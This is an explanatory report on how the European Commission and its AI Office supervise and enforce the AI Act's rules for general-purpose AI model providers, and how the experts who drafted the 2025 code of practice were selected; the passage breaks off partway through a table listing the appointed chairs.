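# How regulators supervise providers of general-purpose AI models and select experts to draft rules

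## The EU rules for general-purpose AI models and the bodies that apply them

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its articles concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and the duties grow with the risk of the use. The Act bans a few uses outright (the European Commission's *AI Act* page counts nine, including social scoring), attaches strict duties to a longer list of "high-risk" uses, and leaves most other uses alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build their products, and puts duties on the model's developer whatever the eventual use. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the only supervisor for the models is the European Commission, the EU's executive, which does this work for the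 whole EU through a part of its staff called the AI Office.

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one during the negotiations, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. The chapter is short and leaves much detail open. Outside experts wrote the code of practice that spells out what companies should do, and a panel of 60 outside experts now advises the AI Office on enforcement.

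### Models, providers and downstream providers

The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the AI Act that a model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system under the Act. For example, ChatGPT is the system through which most people use the model GPT.

*Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are examples. "Significant generality" is vague, so the Commission tried to quantify it in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts under these guidelines if its training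 took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, and 10^23 is about the number developers use to train a model with one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on a large dataset. The threshold is only a guide, so the definition can exclude a model above it that lacks real generality and include a smaller but versatile one.

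A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The French company Mistral, for example, is the provider of the Mistral models. The same rules apply to OpenAI, the American provider of GPT, except that a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. "Placing on the market" covers downloads, cloud services, access through a programming interface and release inside the provider's own app. The Commission interprets it as also covering a model that a company uses only internally, if the internal process is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Act exempts models in research, development or prototyping before their release, so the boundary lies somewhere between a laboratory prototype and an unreleased model already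 in practical use. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model kept in-house stays out of scope.

A downstream provider builds an AI model into its own AI system. For example, a software firm might pay for access to one of Mistral's models and use it to make a CV-sorting tool. Recruitment is among the high-risk uses, so the firm will have legal duties for its tool, which it cannot meet without knowing what the model can and cannot do. The legal definition also covers companies that build systems on their own models, but the term matters mainly when a firm depends on another company's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets such a firm report a model provider that it believes has broken the rules.

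Many firms also train a model further on their own data before they use it. Under the guidelines, such a firm becomes a provider only if the extra training takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Even then, it only has to document its own changes and the new training data.

### What every provider must do

*Article 53* in the European Commission's edition sets out four duties for providers. A provider must keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to comply with the law themselves. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting notices in which rightsholders reserve their works from automated copying and analysis.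 It must also publish a summary of the content used to train the model, following a template from the AI Office.

Of these four, providers must publish only the summary. They give the technical documentation to authorities that ask for it, and the rest of the information to firms that build on the model. The Act's confidentiality rules cover everything the authorities obtain under Article 53, including trade secrets.

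Open-source developers have a partial exception. A provider need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream providers, or appoint an EU representative, if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and publishes its parameters, its architecture and information on its use. The Commission reads these conditions strictly, and a developer that makes money from the licence loses the exception. All providers must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary.

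### Models with systemic risk

There is no open-source exception for models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

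*Article 55* gives the providers of these models further duties:

- They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether the risks come from the model's development, its release or its use.
- They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 3 counts as serious an incident that leads to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.
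- They must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure behind it, against cyberattack and theft.

Capability is hard to measure, so the law uses training computation as a proxy. Under *Article 51*, the Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines. A processor that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 300 years to do this, so developers run thousands of processors in parallel. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel that a model may pose a systemic risk.

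A provider can contest the presumption. Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, for instance because it used a lot of computation but still lags behind the best models. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If the Commission rejects it, the duties count from the day the model passed the threshold, so objecting does not delay them. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk.

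The weakness of the arrangement is that high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the best models of the day, while the threshold of 10^25 is a fixed number that dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Act obliges the Commission to adjust the number when the state of the art makes this necessary. A review was on the Commission's internal list of priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, however, the Commission had not committed to a change, and the official text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. If the threshold stays the same, the extra duties will reach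 companies whose models are well behind the frontier, and each company will have to comply or argue that the duties should not apply to its model.

### The supervisor and its advisers

The AI Office has no separate legal existence. Article 3 of the AI Act describes it as a function of the Commission and says that any reference to it means the Commission. A demand for documents or a fine is therefore a Commission act, even if AI Office staff did all the work. The Commission also has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, restates this. In the same law, the Parliament and the Council urged the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people on the eve of enforcement, according to Stan's *EU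 AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

Several bodies advise the Commission, but none can take decisions against companies. The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states, one of which chairs it. It discusses guidelines and draft Commission acts, and the AI Office serves as its secretariat. The Commission lists ten Board meetings between September 2024 and November 2026. The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026 to advise the AI Office on general-purpose models. The Advisory Forum, whose members include large and small companies, civil society organisations and academics, gives technical advice to the Board and the Commission.

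### Which rules bind

Rules about general-purpose models come in several forms, with different authors and different legal force.

| Type of rule | Who writes it | Does it bind? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (an EU regulation) | The Commission proposes it; the Parliament and the Council amend and adopt it | Yes, directly in every member state | The AI Act of 2024 |
| Implementing regulation | The Commission, where a law empowers it | Yes | The 2025 rules that set up the scientific panel |
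| Guideline | The Commission | No | The July 2025 guidelines on who counts as a provider |
| Code of practice | For general-purpose models, 13 independent experts whom the AI Office appointed | No; companies choose whether to sign | The code of July 2025 |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | No, but following it brings a legal advantage | None yet for general-purpose models |

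The Commission can also adopt delegated acts, which are binding and can amend or supplement minor parts of a law. It would need one to change the 10^25 threshold.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that departs from them takes a risk. The code is also voluntary. Its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, describe practical ways to meet Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the full code, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other adequate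 means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list and must do the same for all of its duties.

Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to make the case that it complies, but not a presumption of conformity. That presumption comes from following a harmonised standard, and it means the authorities must assume that the company complies with whatever the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The recitals of the 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, describe the legal effect of such codes as limited, and for that reason the Parliament and the Council withdrew the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. The European Parliament's research service notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies for a standard on general-purpose models, and the service points companies to the code instead.

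### The calendar

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The duties of providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Press reports sometimes confused these two dates. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) said companies had until August 2026 to comply, but they had to comply from August 2025, a year before the Commission could punish breaches.

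Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make any model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025 comply with the rules, a deadline the Commission repeated in its July 2026 answers on the code. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

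The same three questions recur from the drafting of the law to the first formal requests to companies in autumn 2026: what the supervisor can do, who its advisers are and how it chooses them, and what the public can see.

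## 2023 to 2024: the supervisory powers written into the AI Act

Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on the AI Act on 9 December 2023. According to European Sources Online, a database on EU policy, the Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July. Chapter V sets out the duties for general-purpose models. Articles 88 to 94 contain powers to enforce those duties, and Article 101 adds the power to impose fines.

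### Why the Commission supervises the models

The Act has most AI systems policed like ordinary products, by the same kind of national market surveillance authorities that check toys, lifts or machinery in every member state and can order dangerous ones off the market. This works well enough for a CV-sorting tool sold in two or three countries, but it is slow for a product sold across the EU. Under Articles 79 and 81 of the text published by the Council of the EU, a national authority that restricts an AI system must normally give the other member states and the Commission three months to object. If any of them objects, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide whether the restriction was justified.

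A large general-purpose model is on sale throughout the EU from the start, and systems in all 27 member states may depend on it. Under the national procedure, many authorities would have asked the same few companies the same technical questions, and each would have needed staff who could judge the answers. The official reason for central supervision, given in recital 162 of the Act's preamble, is that it makes the best use of expertise at EU level. The Digital Services Act of 2022, the EU's law on online platforms, had also set a precedent by making the Commission the main supervisor of the largest platforms and search engines.

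Leaving the detail to a code was partly a political compromise. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly argued for codes of conduct instead of detailed legal requirements for general-purpose AI models. Technology companies also lobbied against binding rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, concludes in its investigation *Coded for Privileged Access* that the December talks severely weakened most of the binding duties and left important safeguards on fundamental rights and copyright to a voluntary code.

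A code was also practical because it could be ready much sooner than legislation. Methods for testing models were new and changing quickly, and the Act had taken more than three years from proposal to publication. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, nine months after the Act entered into force.

Because of this choice, a company that breaks a commitment in the code has not necessarily broken the law. The Commission can fine it only for infringing the Act or refusing to cooperate, but takes the code commitments into account when setting the amount.

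### What can start a case

Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" Chapter V and tells it to entrust the work to the AI Office. A national authority therefore cannot investigate or fine a provider over its duties for a model. If the authority needs something from the provider for its own work, such as an investigation of a recruitment tool built on the model, it can ask the Commission to use those powers where necessary and proportionate.

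The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI and runs a guide to the Act, thinks private citizens may be able to reach the Commission indirectly. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, and the authority could then ask the Commission to act. The institute acknowledges that this reading is unconfirmed, because Article 85 may cover only complaints about AI systems, not models.

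The AI Office can monitor providers without a specific trigger. Article 89 lets it take the "necessary actions" to check that they comply, including whether signatories keep to the code of practice. Monitoring places no specific demand on providers and carries no penalty of its own. But Article 53 obliges every provider to cooperate with the Commission, and the Future of Life Institute thinks it highly plausible that the Commission could fine a breach of that duty. In its guidelines, the Commission says it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the code, while companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information than signatories, as Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

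Article 89 also gives downstream providers the right to complain. A complaint must name a contact point at the model provider, describe the facts, cite the provisions at issue and explain why the downstream provider believes they were broken. Downstream providers are well placed to notice problems, since they work with the model daily and receive documentation that the public never sees. But they may hesitate to report a supplier on which their own product depends. The Act sets no deadline for the AI Office to answer their complaints, whereas the July 2026 amendment gives the Office four months to reply when a national authority asks it to look into an AI system that the Office supervises.

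The scientific panel can start a case with a qualified alert under Article 90. It needs reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. A simple majority of the panel must support the alert, and the alert must state the facts and reasons behind it. After informing the AI Board, the Commission can use any of its powers to assess the matter, but it does not have to act on the alert. Article 90 gives the provider no right to answer the alert, so the provider's chance to respond comes when the Commission makes a demand.

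### Requests for information

Under Article 91 the Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require a provider to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission need not suspect a breach to do so. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information for it, if the panel gives good reasons and the information is necessary and proportionate for its work.

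The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting information, but no prior step is required. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information needed, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The Act does not set a minimum or maximum time for the reply.

The provider must supply the information requested. Its lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. It can be fined for such an answer or for failing to reply. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of turnover or €15 million, the same as for breaking the substantive rules. Christoph gives the maximum for these failures as 1% or €7.5 million, but Article 101 has no such lower tier. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to decide in advance who will handle requests and who will check the accuracy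 of the replies.

### Evaluations and access to the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to find out how it behaves, beyond what the provider's documents show. It can do this to check compliance if the information from an Article 91 request was insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the panel, but only for models with systemic risk. If the panel issues an alert about a smaller model, the Commission would have to designate it as a systemic-risk model before evaluating it on this second ground.

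The AI Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards before asking for access. The Commission can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, under procedural rules it adopted in July 2026.

The Commission can request access to a model through an API, the interface that other programs use to reach it, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Testers using an ordinary API see only the model's answers, while deeper access could let them examine the software around the model or test a version without its usual filters. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline.

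A provider that refuses the Commission access to its model risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. But Article 92 gives the Commission no means of forcing access, so an evaluation depends on the provider's cooperation or its wish to avoid the fine.

### Measures, up to recall

Article 93 covers what the Commission can ask a provider to change. It can request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

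- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties and the duty of foreign providers to appoint an EU representative;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restriction of the model's availability, its withdrawal or its recall.

The list does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk, so the Commission cannot use the first item to tell a provider to comply with them. If a provider neglects these duties, the Commission can evaluate the model and ask for measures against the risk it finds, or it can fine the provider directly for the infringement.

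The Commission may again begin with a structured dialogue. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation without a finding against them by offering to change their conduct. The procedure is faster than litigation, but enforcement of the commitments is weaker than under the Digital Services Act, which lets the Commission reopen a case and fine a company that breaks its commitments. Article 93 of the AI Act has no clause on reopening, and Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine.

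Withdrawal and recall come from product law, where withdrawal stops further supply and recall brings back what customers already have. If a model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can do both by switching off access. The provider of an open model cannot retrieve the copies users have downloaded. The Commission can request that a provider withdraw or recall a model and can fine it for refusing, but Articles 88 to 94 give the Commission no power to block a model directly.

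### The provider's rights and the price of refusal

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, adapted as necessary. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company what legal remedies it has. It must also hear the company before acting and give it at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

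Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. The provider can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

Article 101 allows fines on four grounds: infringing the relevant provisions of the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, refusing access for an evaluation, and failing to carry out a requested measure. In each case the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

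| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €10 million | €300,000 | €15 million |

For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Below €500 million, the maximum is a fixed €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. It equals 7.5% of turnover for a company with €200 million and exceeds a full year's turnover for one with €10 million. Article 99, which covers fines for AI systems, caps small firms' fines at the lower of a percentage and a fixed amount. Article 101 has no such rule for model providers, so a small developer has to rely on the general requirement that a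 fine be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

### How strict the order is

Christoph describes the powers as an escalating sequence of document requests, evaluations and measures, all backed by fines. In its answers on the start of enforcement, the European Commission similarly calls technical compliance dialogues (the AI Office's informal exchanges with providers) its "first tool of choice". It may use the formal powers if these talks are not sufficient.

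The AI Act makes one supervisory step depend on another in only two cases. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only after an information request has fallen short, and the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation. The AI Office can evaluate a model for systemic risk without first requesting documents, and the Commission can fine a provider for infringing Article 53 without first requesting any measure. Even restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has no precondition of its own except that it be necessary and appropriate, although the provider still has a right to a hearing.

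Gradual escalation is therefore mostly Commission policy, which the Commission could change without amending the Act. This lets it act quickly in an emergency. It also means that a provider cannot insist on a dialogue, and that outsiders cannot identify a point at which the Commission must end talks and act.

### What the Digital Services Act has and the model rules lack

The Commission enforces both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, often against the same companies. The Digital Services Act gives it several tools that it does not have for general-purpose models. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council used the Digital Omnibus on AI to give the AI Office many of these tools for certain AI systems. They did not amend Articles 88 to 94 or 101 of the AI Act, which set out the Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models. The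 AI systems covered are mainly those that a provider builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

| Power | Digital Services Act: largest platforms | AI Act: general-purpose models | AI Act: systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information from | The company and others likely to know, such as its auditors | The provider | The provider, or a deployer in the same group |
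| Inspect premises | Yes | No | Yes, within the EU |
| Order a company to keep documents | Yes | No express power | Yes |
| Impose periodic penalty payments | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | No | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Maximum fine for breaking the main rules | 6% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Usually 3% or €15 million; 7% or €35 million for banned practices |
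| Duty to publish decisions on fines | Yes | None in these articles | Yes |

On-site inspections let officials enter offices, copy records and question staff. Without them, the Commission learns about a model mainly from what the provider chooses to hand over and has few ways to discover that a document is missing. This matters less for companies that develop their models in the United States, since the new inspection power for AI systems covers only premises in the EU. The Commission would probably learn more from technical access to those companies' models than from visiting their Brussels offices.

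An inspection of a system may also reveal something about the underlying model. The amendment lets the AI Office use what it collects for the purposes of the AI Act as a whole, which on its face includes the chapter on models. Nobody has tested this, and a company would probably object to an inspection whose real target was the model.

Periodic penalty payments are daily charges that run until a company complies. Article 101 mentions them once, in a sentence on how to calculate "the fine or periodic penalty payment", but no provision on models lets the Commission impose them. The phrase looks like a leftover from drafting. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, a daily charge at the rate in the Digital Services Act could reach about €5.5 million. At that rate, it would take 219 days to reach €1.2 billion, the largest single fine the company could face under Article 101. The threat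 of a fine is therefore large enough, but the Commission lacks a penalty that grows each day, which is most useful when a company is delaying rather than openly refusing.

The AI Act's rules for models are stronger than the Digital Services Act in two respects. Under Article 93, the Commission can directly ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the Digital Services Act, it can only ask the national regulator where the platform is established to seek a restriction through the courts, and only if an infringement persists and causes serious harm after all other powers have failed. The Commission can also fine model providers up to 3% of turnover for withholding information or giving misleading information, compared with 1% for platforms.

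### No approval before release

A provider can release a general-purpose model, even one with systemic risk, without the Commission's permission. It must notify the Commission when the model passes the computation threshold, assess the risks and keep its documentation ready. Once it has done this, it can release the model the same day. The Act is stricter about certain high-risk AI systems, which need an outside assessment before they go on sale. The 2026 amendment makes the AI Office responsible for that assessment where it supervises the system.

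Requiring approval before release would have given the Commission the most influence when problems are easiest to fix. It would also have required the AI Office to judge every major model, when companies publish new ones every few months and experts disagree about how to test them. Slow reviews would have delayed models that posed no unusual risk, while rushing them would have meant officially approving models the office had barely examined.

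The chosen design is weakest where harm comes quickly or cannot be undone. The provider can notify the Commission before release, and the AI Office can use that time for a dialogue. But release does not require a licence, so the Commission cannot stop a determined provider by refusing one. A restriction imposed a few weeks later may still prevent most of the damage from a hosted model, but it may come too late for an open model with a dangerous capability.

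### The debate over a supervisor inside the Commission

The main objection to the arrangement is that the AI Office lacks independence. It belongs to the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, which also promotes the European AI industry. Its decisions are those of the Commission, a political body that proposes laws, negotiates trade agreements and answers to the European Parliament. Article 70 of the Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, but the Act has no similar rule protecting the AI Office's independence from the rest of the Commission.

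Critics can point to actual pressure. Corporate Europe Observatory describes a US executive order of February 2025 that threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and fines on American technology companies. It also cites a Bloomberg report that the US mission to the EU had called the draft code too burdensome and pressed for a pause in applying the AI Act. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told the group that the Trump administration was putting heavy pressure on the EU not to enforce its rules. Most leading model providers are American, so a large fine on one could become a trade dispute, and the Commission would handle both the fine and the dispute. Pressure also comes from within the Commission, which has made simpler rules and competitiveness a priority. In February 2025, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden".

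The worry is about incentives. None of this proves that the Commission has dropped or softened a case against a model provider, and it could not have brought one before August 2026. The EU treaties also forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. But the effect of incentives is hard to check from outside, because a case the Commission decides not to open leaves little trace.

The case for central supervision rests largely on experience with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. National authorities enforce that law, and Christoph writes that dividing the work among them has slowed enforcement and that some have been criticized for limited resources and inconsistent decisions. Christoph also notes that few people are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models. If 27 authorities competed for them, most would have none. Smaller member states would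 also face the largest companies alone, and a provider could settle where the regulator was weakest.

The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act partly supports this view. Within months of the rules taking effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, it opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they persuaded platforms to take the rules more seriously. The comparison is limited because the team behind those cases was larger and had years of experience in competition law to draw on, while the AI Office is still building its expertise.

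The need for expertise is a reason to have one supervisor for the whole EU, but that supervisor need not be part of the Commission. A separate EU agency could pool the same experts and be further removed from trade negotiations. The European Securities and Markets Authority, for example, supervises and fines credit rating agencies directly. But an agency takes years to set up, and the case law of the Court of Justice limits how much discretion the EU institutions can delegate to it.

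Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has sufficient powers and resources. By August 2029, the Commission must also report on the structure of enforcement and whether an EU agency may be needed. In both reviews, it will be assessing a system in which it is the supervisor, although it must take account of the views of the Parliament, the Council and the AI Board.

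## 2024: choosing the experts who drafted the code of practice

The AI Act set a deadline for the code of practice but no method for choosing who would draft it. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite model providers to take part and lets academics, civil society and other companies support the process. The AI Office created the role of independent chair, which Article 56 does not mention, and wrote the criteria for filling it.

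The Commission had at first planned a narrower process. In July 2024 a group of MEPs wrote to complain that it meant to "initially involve only interested providers" and so risked letting them set the practices on their own terms (ANSA, *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses*, 2024). The MEPs wanted civil society, academics and other companies involved as well. Public and political pressure led the Commission to open up the process, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

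Zenner and Kutterer write in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, an opinion article from the weeks before the appointments, that the AI Office used the Commission's experience with the EU's code of practice on disinformation as a blueprint for the new code. Many auditors thought that companies had promised too little in the first version of the disinformation code, from 2018. The Commission then pushed the companies to do better, brought in civil society and made the participants appoint an independent academic as chair.

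### The criteria for chairs

The European AI Office published its *Call for Expression of Interest* on 30 July 2024 and closed applications on Sunday 25 August, which gave applicants less than four weeks during the Brussels summer break. Prospective participants and chairs used the same form.

The AI Office planned four working groups, on transparency and copyright, the identification and assessment of systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and risk management inside the companies. Each group would have a chair and, "as appropriate", vice-chairs, and one chair would coordinate the whole text. According to the call, the chairs' main task was to synthesise what participants submitted. But the chairs also wrote the drafts, and Zenner and Kutterer call them the "de facto pen holders". Deciding which of several hundred comments ended up in the text gave them a good deal of influence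 over it.

The AI Office listed three criteria for the role:

- **Expertise** in the subject of at least one working group. Applicants could prove it with professional experience, publications, academic qualifications or posts, research projects, awards or something similar. They did not need a doctorate, whereas the later scientific panel requires one or equivalent experience.
- **Ability to do the job.** The proof was experience of similar work, such as summarising comments from many parties, moderating large discussions or reporting regularly on progress. Applicants also had to be available every week from September 2024 to April 2025, with some intensive periods.
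- **Independence.** Applicants could have no financial or other interest that might affect their independence, impartiality or objectivity, and they had to undertake to act in the public interest. They had to declare any direct or indirect interests related to the code and attach a CV.

An outsider can check the first two against publications and past jobs. Independence is harder to check, because the evidence for it was mainly the applicant's own declaration. The call doesn't list disqualifying ties, set a minimum period since leaving an AI company or include a rule on research grants from one. So the AI Office had to decide case by case whether, for example, a former job at a model provider "could affect" someone's judgement.

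The AI Office also made the selection alone. The call gives the AI Board and the Parliament no part in it, and provides for no outside jury and no appeal. Member states had a say in the drafting, but not in the choice of experts. The AI Office said only that the successful applicants' declarations and CVs "might be made publicly available".

Neither the chairs nor the participants were paid, so they did not depend on the Commission for income, which helps their independence from the supervisor. Unpaid work also favours people whose employers will let them spend working hours on a public task for eight months, so it matters who funds those employers. The workload was substantial. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, credits a large part of the code's adoption to the vice-chairs, who brought "hands-on expertise" and put in "countless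 hours". A contractor handled the logistics, and its own commercial ties later drew a complaint.

### What participants had to prove

The participants formed a "plenary", which met online and commented on each draft. Nearly 1,000 people attended its first meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Only those who had signed up by the August deadline and passed an eligibility check could attend. Everyone else could comment only through a parallel public consultation, which received almost 430 submissions.

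Plenary participants did not have to be independent, since the companies were there to represent their own interests. The eligibility tests differed by type of applicant.

| Applicant | Required link to the EU | Other proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Existing or planned operations | That it fits the AI Act's definition of a provider |
| Downstream provider or industry association | Existing or planned operations | A legitimate interest in the code |
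| Academic, independent expert or expert organisation | None | Expertise in at least one working group's subject |
| Civil society, rightsholders' or other stakeholder organisation | An actual presence | A legitimate interest, and that it represents a group the code affects |

All organisations also had to be in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbyists and interest groups.

The AI Office accepted fairly light evidence of "planned operations". A model provider that was not yet active in the EU could qualify if it had released a model elsewhere and taken genuine steps to open an EU office or appoint a legal representative. A downstream provider did not need to have released a model, but it had to have taken the same steps and to show its interest in the code with documents such as its articles of association. Academics joined as individuals, not on behalf of their universities,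 and could live anywhere.

Civil society organisations faced the strictest eligibility test. An American company that planned to enter the European market could take part, but an American charity with the same plans could not. European groups that spoke only for themselves were also ineligible, as were individual rightsholders, such as a publisher worried about the use of its books in training. The AI Office encouraged them to work through an organisation that represented their interests. It justified treating companies and charities differently on the grounds that the AI Act is meant to regulate the EU market, so organisations with no presence there would not be affected by the code. This argument works well for trade associations but is weaker for research and campaign groups outside the EU that follow the large American developers closely, although their staff could apply as individual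 experts.

Model providers had two further advantages because the code was addressed mainly to them. They were invited to separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round, and at the closing meeting they could say whether they expected to use the code.

The AI Office also reserved the right to decide whether to publish participants' names. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page links to a list of the professional organisations that took part. The list does not name the individual academics and experts, and one person filed a formal request for their names through AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents.

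### The 13 appointees

The Commission announced the chairs and vice-chairs on 30 September 2024, the day of the first plenary. Zenner and Kutterer had expected it to name eight, or nine with a coordinator, by mid-September. IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted the announcement, which lists 13 people with their countries and short biographies.

| Expert | Role | Background at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nuria Oliver (Spain) | Co-chair, transparency | AI researcher; director of the ELLIS Alicante Foundation |
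| Alexander Peukert (Germany) | Co-chair, copyright | Law professor in Frankfurt |
| Rishi Bommasani (US) | Vice-chair, transparency | Researcher on the social impact of general-purpose models at Stanford |
| Céline Castets-Renard (France) | Vice-chair, copyright | Law professor in Ottawa |
| Matthias Samwald (Austria) | Chair, risk assessment | Associate professor of AI at the Medical University of Vienna |
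| Marta Ziosi (Italy) | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Postdoctoral researcher on AI standards at Oxford |
| Alexander Zacherl (Germany) | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Independent systems designer; formerly at the UK AI Safety Institute and DeepMind |
| Yoshua Bengio (Canada) | Chair, risk mitigation | Professor in Montréal; winner of the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning |
| Daniel Privitera (Italy and Germany) | Vice-chair, risk mitigation | Head of the KIRA Center, an AI policy nonprofit in Berlin |
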